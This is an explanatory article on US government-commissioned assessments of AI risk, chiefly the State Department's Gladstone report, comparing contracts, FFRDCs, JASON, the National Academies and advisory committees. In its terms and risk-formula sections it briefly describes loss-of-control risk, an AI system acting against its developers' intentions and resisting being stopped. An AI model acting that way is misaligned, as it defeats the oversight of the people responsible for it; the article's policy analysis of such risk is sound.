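# US government-commissioned assessments of AI risk and their use in national security policy

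## What is a government-commissioned AI risk assessment?

A government-commissioned AI risk assessment is a study of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) that a government agency requests from people outside the agency. The agency sets the question and usually pays for the work, but the conclusions are the authors' own. The best-known American example is *Defense in Depth* (2024), an action plan against catastrophic AI risk by Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall of the company Gladstone AI. They delivered the plan, usually called the Gladstone report, to the State Department on 26 February 2024. A disclaimer on its first page states that the authors produced it "for review by the United States Department of State", that they alone are responsible for its contents, and that their views "do not reflect the views" of the department or the US government.

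Some headlines presented a commissioned report's findings as the State Department's own. WIOD's *State Dept* (2024), a story from a Miami radio station, attributed the warning of an "extinction-level" threat to the department in its headline and said in its text that the department had compiled the report. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that a department official confirmed the commission to CNN that same week and stressed that the report does not represent the government's views. Commissioning a report means only that officials thought the question worth asking, whereas a finding by the department would mean that officials, some of them with access to classified intelligence, had examined the claim and endorsed it on the department's behalf. The disclaimer is not evidence that the department disagreed with the report, since such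 wording is standard on government-funded studies.

### Five kinds of document

Debates about AI policy run together five kinds of document, which differ in who writes them, for whom, and with what force.

| Document | Who writes it | For whom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned assessment | People outside the agency, such as a company, a research center or a panel of scientists | The agency that asked | None; the agency may ignore it |
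| Intelligence assessment | Analysts in the intelligence agencies | The president, senior officials, commanders, Congress | An official judgment, but no order to act |
| Report for Congress | Researchers who work for Congress, or an agency that Congress has told to report | Members and committees | None; members may use it in lawmaking and oversight |
| Test of one model | Government evaluators, sometimes with outside testers | Officials who deal with that model, often its developer too | Whatever a rule attaches to the result |
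| Policy decision | The president or an official with legal authority | Agencies and, where the law allows, companies | Binding within that authority |

Documents on the same subject can belong in different rows. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) is a policy decision that gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists for members of Congress what each agency must do under the order and by when, but it doesn't itself require any agency to act. The tests matter because the order gives one official the power to act on them. Tech Policy Press points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity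 agency, makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the classified threshold. The intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of 2026 differs from these documents because it gives the government's own view. The Gladstone report belongs in the top row, and people who cite it as proof of what "the government" believes are treating it as if it belonged one row down.

### From question to decision

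The wording of the question behind an assessment settles much of what follows. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, a State Department bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list of dangers it monitors. By that account, the bureau faced a fairly narrow choice about its own duties, but it received a plan for the whole government, with export controls, a new regulatory agency and changes to international law.

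Some assessments begin with a requirement from Congress. In December 2022, Congress required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and that requirement is now in the U.S. Code. They turned to a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) at the research organization RAND. An FFRDC is a non-government body that works for a sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroid impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. A sponsor may also ask whether something is possible at all. The Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) reported that nobody had documented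 a credible way to do it.

Choosing authors who are both expert and independent is difficult, because the people an agency would want as outside judges are often the people it would like to fund or hire. The front matter of the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) records two departures from the expert committee that wrote it. One member resigned on starting research funded by the department. The other left to avoid a potential conflict of interest and two months later took a post in the department's risk office.

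These assessments rely mostly on reading, briefings and interviews. JASON heard from fifteen briefers, including several government officials, and read both classified material and public papers. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on their plan and talked with more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies and research groups. Assessors see what their informants choose to show them, and readers outside government can seldom check that information.

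After an assessment is delivered, the sponsor and any other agency whose work it touches can comment on the findings and contest them. In January 2008, for example, the National Research Council gave the Department of Homeland Security a draft that criticized the department's analysis of biological attacks. The department's science directorate wrote a rebuttal, *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), before the final report came out that September.

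The agency may then make a decision based on the assessment, or do nothing. In 2008 the council advised that the department's biological risk model "should not be used as a basis for decision making". Two years later a second committee found that the updates since then had been "incremental", according to the Center for Public Integrity. The public record on the Gladstone report ends before any decision. TIME asked the State Department what the bureau had decided about monitoring AI and got no reply.

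### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Gladstone report used GPT-4 as its reference point in early 2024, but GPT-4 stopped being a frontier model long ago.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Harris and colleagues define it as a system that "can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains", including long-term planning. TIME's story on the same report defines it as a technology that could do most tasks at or above human level. A system could meet TIME's definition years before it met the report's, so a prediction of "AGI by 2028" means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using. Harris and colleagues define "catastrophic risk" even more loosely, as the risk of catastrophic events up to and including human extinction, with no minimum severity.

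These assessments divide the dangers into two categories. Weaponization risk is the risk that people use AI to design or carry out attacks, including biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and cannot be stopped. The two risks require different defenses. Protecting a model from theft does a lot to reduce weaponization risk but little to reduce loss-of-control risk, because loss of control starts with the developer's own copy.

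"Aligned" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has two meanings. In the technical sense, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and researchers fear loss of control when alignment fails. Officials also use the word for AI that serves American interests. The State Department official who spoke to CNN used it this way, saying, in Egan's paraphrase, that the department constantly assesses how AI is aligned with its goal of protecting US interests at home and abroad. A model that helps a hostile army plan a cyberattack, as its users intend, is aligned in the technical sense even though it threatens those interests.

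### Risk as a product of three factors

US security agencies often break risk into three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank study of AI and global security, threat means the actors who might do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm. To use the formula, an analyst estimates the probability that a dangerous event occurs in a given year (threat), the probability that the defenses then fail (vulnerability), and the loss if they do (consequence). Multiplying the three gives the average loss expected per year.

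Suppose a hypothetical town sits behind a levee. A flood high enough to test the levee comes once in 50 years (a probability of 0.02 a year), the levee fails in one in ten such floods (0.1), and a failure costs $500 million. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $1 million a year. Reinforcing the levee to halve its chance of failure would save an average of $500,000 a year, which the town can compare with the price of the work.

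The calculation is useful because each number is based on evidence. River gauges show how often floods occur, engineers can model the levee, and records of past damage give the losses. The National Research Council traces this use of the formula to flood forecasts on the Thames in the nineteenth century. But it notes that even a mature risk estimate may be uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more.

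Now suppose the event is an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a large region for weeks. Experts put the chance of a serious attempt at between 1% and 10% a year, the chance of success at between 1% and 10%, and the loss at between $10 billion and $100 billion. Each range is only tenfold, which would be good agreement for a subject like this. But multiplying the three estimates gives a risk of anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion a year. Hardly any federal program would pay for itself at the bottom of that range, while even a very expensive one would at the top. Tenfold uncertainty in each estimate has become thousandfold uncertainty in the result.

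The formula also treats the factors as independent, but an intelligent attacker makes them depend on each other. Suppose half of a country's hospital networks are well defended, so that one attack in five succeeds, and half are poorly defended, so that four in five succeed. Average vulnerability is 0.5. If attackers try one hospital in ten each year, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% of hospitals breached. But attackers who can tell which networks are weak will direct every attempt at those and breach 8%. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that flaws in methods built on the formula can make them unreliable guides to spending on protection against terrorists. The National Research Council adds that analysts will overstate what a defense achieves if they ignore attackers' ability to switch targets, and understate it if they ignore deterrence.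 When the risk is loss of control, threat and vulnerability are also hard to separate. The Federation of American Scientists observes that weak oversight of a powerful AI system, a vulnerability, could produce the system that becomes the threat.

The underlying problem is that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale the Gladstone report describes, so there are no cases to count or to check a model against. JASON met the same problem with terrorism and concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have never occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that analysts of frontier AI cannot even list all the outcomes to which they would assign probabilities.

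Experts still estimate the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe when asked. In one study, cited at the start of Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a group of skeptics put it at 0.001 and a "concerned" group at 0.25, a 250-fold gap. Lohn attributes the gap to the way a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the true chance could be as low as one in six, if the hidden faces are all blank, or as high as four in six, if they all have stars. If every face were visible, these three numbers would be the same. Likewise, a policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell whether the expert has firm evidence for both a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of avoiding it, or has almost no evidence, split one to three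 between danger and safety.

Gladstone also asked staff at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Egan reports that their answers ran from 4% to as high as 20%. Gladstone called these estimates informal and probably biased. No such event happened in 2024, but that does little to show which estimates were accurate, because the chance of no event was 96% on the lowest estimate and still 80% on the highest.

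Some analysts argue, with some justification, that this pessimism about numbers goes too far. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a speaker recalled that insurers of the first commercial flights had no data on mid-air collisions. A simple statistical model put the chance of one at about 14% a year, and the 60 years to 2015 brought 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths each, or about 18% a year. A contributor to Lawfare proposes treating human extinction from AI the same way, by using precedents to estimate the chances that someone builds a supremely capable AI, that it is not aligned in the technical sense, and that a displaced species dies out, then multiplying them. Splitting up the question at least shows where two people disagree. But aircraft were already flying when the insurers made their estimate, whereas nobody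 has built the AI in the Lawfare scenario, and the two sides disagree about whether the precedents resemble it closely enough. The product also combines the uncertainty in all three estimates, as in the blackout example.

The formula is still useful as a checklist. The National Research Council rejected it as a tool for calculating terrorism risk but found it a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking a risk into its components. Seismologists cannot predict when an earthquake will strike, so risk managers concentrate on reducing vulnerability and on recovery. Similarly, an agency that does not know how often AI-assisted attackers will target hospitals can still fund better defenses for hospital networks. For cyberattacks, some estimates can also draw on data because, as Lohn notes, intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them.

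## How do executive agencies obtain assessments from outside?

An agency that wants an outside view of AI risk can hire a company, assign the work to a research center it already funds, ask the JASON scientists or the National Academies, or convene a committee of advisers. Congress or the president can also order an agency to obtain a study in one of these ways. The route largely determines who words the question, who picks the authors, what information the authors may see, and whether the public can read the result.

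### A competed contract

The State Department invited bids for what became the Gladstone report. Agencies that buy a study this way follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The agency sets the question in a work statement. The regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* advises agencies to write the work statement themselves, because a contractor that drafts it could tilt it toward its own products or skills.

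Bidders can still influence how an agency words its requirements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), which applies when an agency buys research, directs officials to let potential bidders comment on complex requirements. A company can also approach an agency with a new idea from research it funded itself, and the agency may negotiate with that company without a competition. Few people worked on catastrophic AI risk in 2022, so anyone able to help an agency word a question about it was probably a potential bidder too.

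The contracting officer, who can sign for the government, picks the authors with advice from the agency's technical staff. The agency first invites organizations that the staff consider qualified, based on their similar past work and their reputation in the field. Price matters but doesn't usually decide the outcome. These criteria are harder to apply to a study of a catastrophe that has never happened than to a study of sonar, because no bidder has a record of correct forecasts for officials to check.

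The conflict-of-interest rules aim to keep contractors out of conflicting roles that might bias their judgment and to stop any of them from gaining an unfair advantage over competitors. Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must look for serious conflicts and find a way to avoid or reduce them. The usual remedy is to bar the contractor from some later work. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that designs a training curriculum for an agency cannot be awarded the contract to teach it. In another, a contractor that helps a regulator build a system for processing license applications cannot advise any of the applicants until a reasonable time after that work ends. A company that helped an agency design a license for frontier models would be in much the same position.

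These rules leave officials a lot of discretion. The contracting officer must award the contract to the winning bidder unless the bidder has a conflict of interest that can't be avoided or reduced, and even then the head of the agency, or a designee, can waive the rule in writing. The rules are also harder to apply to AI, because most of their examples concern companies that might profit from a later government contract. Someone assessing AI risk might instead own shares in an AI developer, or run a business that will gain customers if officials take the risk seriously. The general principle about biased judgment could cover such cases, but the examples give a contracting officer little help in recognizing them.

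In December 2022, Congress called for clearer rules on contractors' conflicts of interest, including definitions of several kinds of conflict, such as "impaired objectivity", and examples that cover a contractor's relationships with other organizations (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2025, the Defense Department and two other agencies proposed a rule to carry out the law. The government has since begun to rewrite the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In September 2026, the council in charge proposed new versions of Parts 9 and 35, which have held the rules on conflicts and on research contracts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

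A contract gives the contractor only modest access to other companies' confidential information. A contractor that needs this information must sign agreements with the companies to protect it and use it only for that work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation gives the example of a study of lasers, for which the agency plans to ask laser companies to share what they know. These rules don't oblige the companies to agree, so an AI developer could also refuse. At the end, the contractor gives the agency a report as a permanent record of the work. The agency decides how widely to share it, subject to its own rules on national security and data protection.

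### A task for an FFRDC

An agency that sponsors an FFRDC can give it a new study without holding a new competition. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, these centers also get much more access than ordinary contractors to data from the government and its suppliers, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities. In return, a center must work objectively and independently, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The government also does not intend centers to use their privileged information to compete with private companies.

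This access has led to proposals that FFRDCs check the NSA's tests of AI models. However, the rule covers only the government's suppliers. An FFRDC may be able to obtain data from an AI developer that sells to an agency, but a developer that sells nothing to the government has no special obligation to share data with the center.

The government spends heavily on these centers. Jamison (2026), in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*, reports that a single order to RAND's National Defense Research Institute was worth $452.5 million. It covers research, modeling, simulations and wargames to support defense policy and planning. A sponsor's agreement with its center lasts at most five years, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows renewal after a review. Long relationships let analysts learn how an agency works in practice, but they also give a center a reason to avoid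 annoying the sponsor that will review it, despite its formal duty to be independent.

RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risk took this route, through the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 had already authorized the Department of Homeland Security to set up such centers, according to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024). RAND says the center does its research "by mutual consent" with the department, as a set of separate tasks, so neither can start a study alone. The center describes its assessment as a summary of what is known about each hazard. That method is reasonable for asteroids, which astronomers have observed for decades, but a summary of the existing literature on AI will repeat any errors in that literature.

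A second study from the same center shows how quickly that can happen. In 2024 Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy assessed how AI might affect critical infrastructure over the following ten years. They divided AI into three stages: narrow intelligence, general intelligence and superintelligence. They judged that the technology would "very likely" still be at the narrow stage after ten years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), a summary by the standards organization NISO. Two years later, a single frontier model can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People disagree about whether that is general intelligence, but it clearly isn't narrow in the sense of a system built for one job. An agency that planned its defenses around the forecast would now have to redo that planning.

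### A study by the JASON scientists

JASON is a group of about 70 academics whose security clearances let them work on classified problems. According to WAMC, a public radio station, the group formed itself in 1960. A contractor handles administration. Its duties, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, include preparing proposals for the topics that government sponsors want studied, hosting at least four meetings a year, providing classified facilities and coordinating the final reports.

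The group's most unusual feature is that it chooses its own members. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with many other government advisory panels. A sponsor can choose the question but can't fill the group with people likely to give an answer it would welcome.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is a good case for studying this independence, because it prints the sponsor's question next to the group's reply. The sponsor was the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering. The statement of work began from a firm opinion: to build machines that could cope with unfamiliar and hostile surroundings, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". Four sets of questions followed:

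1. Had researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge in a general way?
2. Had they made enough progress for machines to reason, plan and solve problems in large, uncertain situations?
3. Did neuroscientists understand social thinking well enough for engineers to build systems that users trust, and that can represent those users' goals and plans?
4. Could anyone verify that AI agents would do what people wanted? (This question cited a 2015 open letter on the dangers of AI, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed.)

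JASON heard seventeen presentations over three days in June and July 2016. Nine speakers came from universities, seven from government and one from Google. All the briefings were unclassified, and none covered the department's own AI development programs. The official who arranged the briefings also gave one, so the sponsor influenced what the group heard. But the speakers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for warning about advanced AI, so the sponsor does not appear to have excluded that view.

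JASON's answers to the sponsor's questions were mostly no. It reported real progress, but only in one domain at a time, and said self-driving cars had improved without any "elements of general intelligence". Verification of AI agents was still "immature". JASON advised the department to keep its investment in AGI "modest" and to put significant support into AI that augments human performance. The sponsor had assumed that the department had to build AGI and asked how close the science was. JASON rejected that assumption, which is stronger evidence of its independence than any rule about membership.

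The study's discussion of catastrophic risk has aged badly. JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered the supposed existential threats "at best uninformed". It argued that such fears concerned AGI, a small research area with no revolution in sight, and that the breakthroughs in deep learning (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data) might affect AGI "only modestly". It was fair to link the fears to AGI, but the prediction about deep learning turned out to be wrong, since the systems that now worry officials came out of that field. In June 2017, five months after the date on the report, researchers at Google described the transformer, a neural network design that other researchers later used to build today's general-purpose models.

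Other parts of the study have lasted much better than its dismissal of existential risk. JASON warned that deep neural networks were weak on reliability, accountability and resistance to attack because they approximate functions in spaces with millions of dimensions and fail in ways for which people have very little intuition. The study also found that cutting-edge AI research increasingly required the data and computing power of large organizations. Engineers could already observe both problems in 2016, whereas the dismissal of existential risk depended on a forecast.

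In the same year as the JASON study, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) at Harvard's Belfer Center, on behalf of the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence agencies. They looked for lessons in how the government had handled four earlier technologies: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They proposed three goals for AI policy, which were to preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and mitigate catastrophic risk. The two studies didn't really test each other's claims, since JASON examined the state of the research and Allen and Chan examined the history of policy. Still, an official who read only one of them would have formed a very different view of whether catastrophic AI risk deserved the government's attention, depending on which one it was.

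Sponsors can't pick JASON's members, which protects its independence, but its funding is insecure because they can stop buying its studies. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that the Defense Department had decided not to renew its support. The group survived, and the following year the House of Representatives added $3 million for its overhead costs. FAS observed at the time that demand for such independent evaluations is limited. In 2021, MITRE won a contract to manage the group and its studies. Its ceiling was about $47 million, according to HigherGov, roughly a tenth of the single RAND order of July 2026. The contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In May, the Pentagon began looking for a successor among FFRDCs and university-affiliated research centers only, citing the need for unbiased research.

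JASON's 2017 report appeared in full, with an authorization for public release on its cover. The group also writes classified studies.

### A study by the National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that advise the government. An agency and the academies agree on a written statement of task, and the academies then appoint a committee of volunteer experts. Federal law protects the committee from interference by the agency that pays for its work. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may not use the committee's advice if an agency or a federal officer had "actual management or control" of the committee.

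The same section of the U.S. Code sets out how the academies must behave:

- They publish the names and short biographies of the people they appoint, and give the public a chance to comment.
- They try to avoid conflicts of interest. If they decide that a conflict is unavoidable, they must disclose it publicly.
- They hold most meetings at which the committee gathers information in public. The committee can deliberate in private, but the academies then publish a short summary of the meeting.
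- They publish the final report, or an edited version if it contains material that the law protects, and name the principal outside reviewers.

The academies print committee departures in the front matter of their reports, so there is a record of those from the committee that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis in 2010. A company that writes a report under an ordinary contract has no comparable duty to tell readers who left the project and why.

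President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the National Academies to conduct the study that became *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The Defense Department requested the study and shared its cost with the Army Research Office and the National Academy of Sciences. The order set the study's first question, which was how AI can increase biosecurity risks, including through generative models trained on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the academies still published the report that year.

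The committee had to assess how AI-enabled biological tools could "uniquely" affect the risk. People could already make biological weapons without AI, so the committee had to ask what AI adds to the existing hazard. It also had to ask how the same tools could help with defense, since a tool that designs proteins may help one laboratory make a toxin and another make a treatment. Readers can use the report with the National Academies' 2018 framework for identifying the risks of synthetic biology. A series of studies on a shared framework lets an agency see which of its earlier worries have grown, which is rarely possible with one-off contracts with different companies.

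The study is also limited by its focus on specialized biological tools, such as those that predict and design protein structures. Officials cannot assume that its findings also settle whether a general chatbot could coach an untrained attacker through a laboratory procedure.

### A federal advisory committee

Agencies can also convene their own groups of advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most of these groups. Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that the act generally applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a committee with at least one member who is not a federal employee. The State Department's International Security Advisory Board is one such committee. The text in GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) shows that the act's definition excludes committees created by the National Academies, which is why the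 academies have their own section of the law.

An agency has more control over a federal advisory committee than over JASON or the academies. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), a federal officer must call or approve every meeting in advance, and usually approves the agenda. The agency also generally appoints the members. For example, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Department of the Air Force named fourteen people to the board that gives it independent technical advice.

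The act tries to offset this control in two ways. First, it requires that a committee's membership be fairly balanced in its points of view and that the agency appointing the members not inappropriately influence their advice. Nobody has a precise test for balance, though. A committee on AI could be balanced between developers and their critics but not between people who fear catastrophe and people who think the fear is a distraction, or the reverse. Members who serve as temporary government employees fall under federal ethics rules, but those who represent a group, such as an industry, generally do not, because they are expected to speak for its interests.

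The second safeguard is that the public may attend meetings and inspect the papers, unless the agency closes a meeting for a reason the law allows, such as protecting classified information. According to the U.S. Code, the act does not apply to advisory committees of the Central Intelligence Agency. Committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are also exempt if the director determines that they cannot comply for national security reasons. Outsiders who advise the intelligence agencies about AI may therefore do so without a public agenda or list of members.

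An advisory committee suits recurring questions because its members are already in place and may already have clearances. It is less suited to a long technical study. Members usually have other jobs, and a committee that meets a few times a year is unlikely to conduct two hundred interviews.

### An order from Congress or the president

When Congress or the president orders a study, the order settles some of the decisions about who will produce it. For the RAND assessment, Congress named the officials responsible, and they chose the authors. For the study of AI and biology, the president's order named the academies, so the Defense Department did not choose who would conduct it.

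When Congress or the president orders an assessment, the agency can't avoid the subject. An agency that fears the answer to a question will not normally pay for a study of it, but Congress can require one, and the law then gives members a basis for demanding the result. The disadvantage is that a statute's wording is hard to change. If AI develops in a direction that the drafters didn't foresee, an agency with an ordinary contract can amend the work statement, while an agency under a statute must interpret the wording loosely or wait for Congress to change it. An executive order is easier to alter or revoke. The contract for the biology study continued after its order was revoked, but no standing order then obliged an agency to act on the findings.

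The rules on authors, access and conflicts of interest depend on how the agency obtains the assessment. The RAND analysts worked under the rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and the biology committee worked under those for the National Academies.

### How the routes compare

Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a study describes the models that existed when it was written. JASON was the fastest of the cases here, taking about seven months from the first briefing to the report. The State Department received the Gladstone report sixteen months after calling for bids. The academies' study came out more than a year after the order that requested it, and the RAND assessment took between one and two years from the passage of the law. These are single studies of different sizes, so they give only a rough idea of how long each route usually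 takes.

Clearances and special data rights give outside assessors access to government files, but much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the developers. Whichever route an agency uses, its assessors depend largely on what the developers agree to share. An agency that needs this evidence has to negotiate for it or find a separate legal power to demand it.

| Route | Speed | Independence | Access | Openness |
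|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competed contract | Sixteen months for the Gladstone report, from call for bids to delivery | The agency picks the authors; conflict rules focus on later government work | What the contract provides and companies agree to share | The agency decides, within its security and data rules |
| FFRDC task | No new competition; one to two years for RAND's catastrophic risk study | A duty of objectivity, but the sponsor reviews and renews the agreement | Widest by rule, including sensitive government and supplier data | Varies by task; RAND published its study |
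| JASON study | About seven months for the 2017 study | Picks its own members, but depends on sponsors for funds | Members have clearances; the 2017 study used only unclassified briefings | Some studies public, others classified |
| National Academies study | More than a year for the AI and biology study | Strongest in law; an agency may not use advice it controlled | Depends on the task and on what presenters share | Highest; report, members and main reviewers are public |
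| Federal advisory committee | Quick to start if the committee already exists | The agency usually picks members and approves the agenda | Can include classified material if members have clearances | Open by default, with exceptions for secrets and intelligence agencies |
| Order from Congress or the president | Adds time before the work begins | The agency cannot avoid the question; the rest depends on the route used | Depends on the route used | Depends on the order and the route used |

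## Why did the State Department commission a report on AI, and how was it made?

The State Department commissioned the Gladstone report after two AI entrepreneurs and a former Defense Department official briefed one of its bureaus on the dangers of advanced AI. The three then won the competition to write the report. Nearly everything publicly known about those early talks comes from them, because the department did not respond to TIME's requests for comment.

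### The search for an office in charge

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had founded several AI startups before they took up AI risk. They told VentureBeat that their doubts began in 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and became serious the next year with GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger and far more capable. The brothers concluded that developers could keep improving AI largely by making it bigger. Jeremie Harris said GPT-3 gave them "a 'slope' and a 'y-intercept'", meaning they could see how good AI already was and how fast it would improve with scale. They checked this reasoning with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other leading companies. Then they left their own company and spent a year studying AI safety and briefing officials in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

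They were right to expect rapid progress in AI, which counts in favor of their technical judgment. But they could still be wrong about how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe.

The brothers told TIME that many officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that was responsible, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means stopping the spread of dangerous weapons and the means to make them. Teams in the bureau already worked with other agencies on risks from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Jeremie Harris said in *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 GZERO Media interview, that he and his colleagues had "happened upon" the team.

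The choice of bureau probably shaped the study. An office that works to keep weapons from spreading tends to see AI as something people can steal, copy or export. That view fits a model's trained parameters quite well, since a thief can copy them in full and nobody can recall the copies. It fits AI as a whole less well, because most people use AI for ordinary work, while a weapon such as a nerve agent has no everyday use. A labor or consumer protection agency would have asked a different question and probably received a report about different dangers.

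### The tender

On 26 October 2022, the bureau's Office of the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund invited proposals for a study of advanced AI. According to HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), a database entry for the tender, the office had $250,000 to spend, expected to make one award and accepted applications until 28 November. The fund lets the government respond quickly to high-priority nonproliferation problems that are unexpected or unusually difficult, according to HigherGov's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund* (2021). Its projects include efforts to halt the spread of weapons and destroy existing ones.

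The office wanted a "comprehensive assessment" of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, especially during research and development. Applicants also had to address "both intentional and accidental negative outcomes including misalignment". The Gladstone report's two categories, weaponization risk and loss-of-control risk, correspond closely to the intentional and accidental outcomes in the tender. The office had therefore made this distinction before the authors interviewed anyone for the report.

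In October 2022, "misalignment" was a researchers' term that few diplomats would have used. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, the former Defense Department official, had already briefed the bureau by then, and the Harris brothers had been running courses for senior security officials that covered weaponization and loss of control. The briefings probably influenced the wording of the tender, though there is no public evidence that the three drafted any of it. In 2017 the JASON scientists had rejected their sponsor's assumption that the Defense Department needed to build AGI. Gladstone was much less likely to reject its sponsor's assumptions, because its founders had probably helped to shape them.

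The company was also new. HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* gives its founding date as 23 August 2022, nine weeks before the tender, although the brothers had been giving briefings since 2021. The same office's 2024 call for AI proposals gave technical understanding 30% of the marks and past performance 20%, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*. If the office used similar criteria in 2022, Gladstone would have been strong on technical understanding but had almost no record as a company. The tender entry does not show how many others applied.

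TIME and the authors call the award a contract, but the office had advertised a cooperative agreement, a form of federal assistance similar to a grant. Agencies use contracts to buy things for their own use, whereas cooperative agreements support work that serves a public purpose, with substantial involvement expected from agency staff. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, including its rules on contractors' conflicts of interest, does not govern cooperative agreements. The type of award may also explain why Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, a profile of the company as a federal contractor, lists three awards from the Air Force and none from the State Department.

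Sources disagree about when the department commissioned the report. Gladstone's own announcement, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022. TIME and GZERO Media give November, and VentureBeat says work began in October. The office published the tender in October but accepted applications until 28 November, so it is unlikely to have chosen a winner in October.

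The award itself probably came later. In 2024 the office told applicants to expect an answer within 90 days of the deadline. Gladstone first registered for federal awards on 1 March 2023, and it says it spent thirteen months on the plan, which would mean it started in late January 2023, counting back from delivery. TIME cites public records for its November date, so the office may have made the award in the last two days of that month, though that would have been remarkably fast. Either way, the bureau issued the tender before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so it can't have been reacting to the public excitement and alarm that followed.

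In the same announcement, Gladstone called its work the "first-ever assessment" of proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI. That may be true on a narrow reading, but Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had already discussed catastrophic risk from AI in their 2017 study for the director of IARPA.

### Thirteen months of interviews

In 2023, the authors also wrote a survey of AI technologies and the direction of AI research, with sections on risks and leading companies. They labeled it "Deliverable 2" and cited it in their 247-page action plan.

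For the plan, Harris and colleagues talked with officials from the US, UK and Canadian governments, and with major cloud providers, AI safety organizations, and experts in security and computing. They also mention "formal and informal contacts" at the companies building frontier models. Egan reports that Gladstone said it had spoken to technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

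When GZERO Media asked how the team decided whom to interview, Jeremie Harris said they already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them. The team tried to reach every significant group with an informed opinion, including skeptics of AI risk. Inside the companies, they interviewed people who worked on making models more capable and people who worked on safety. They also visited universities in the United States and the United Kingdom.

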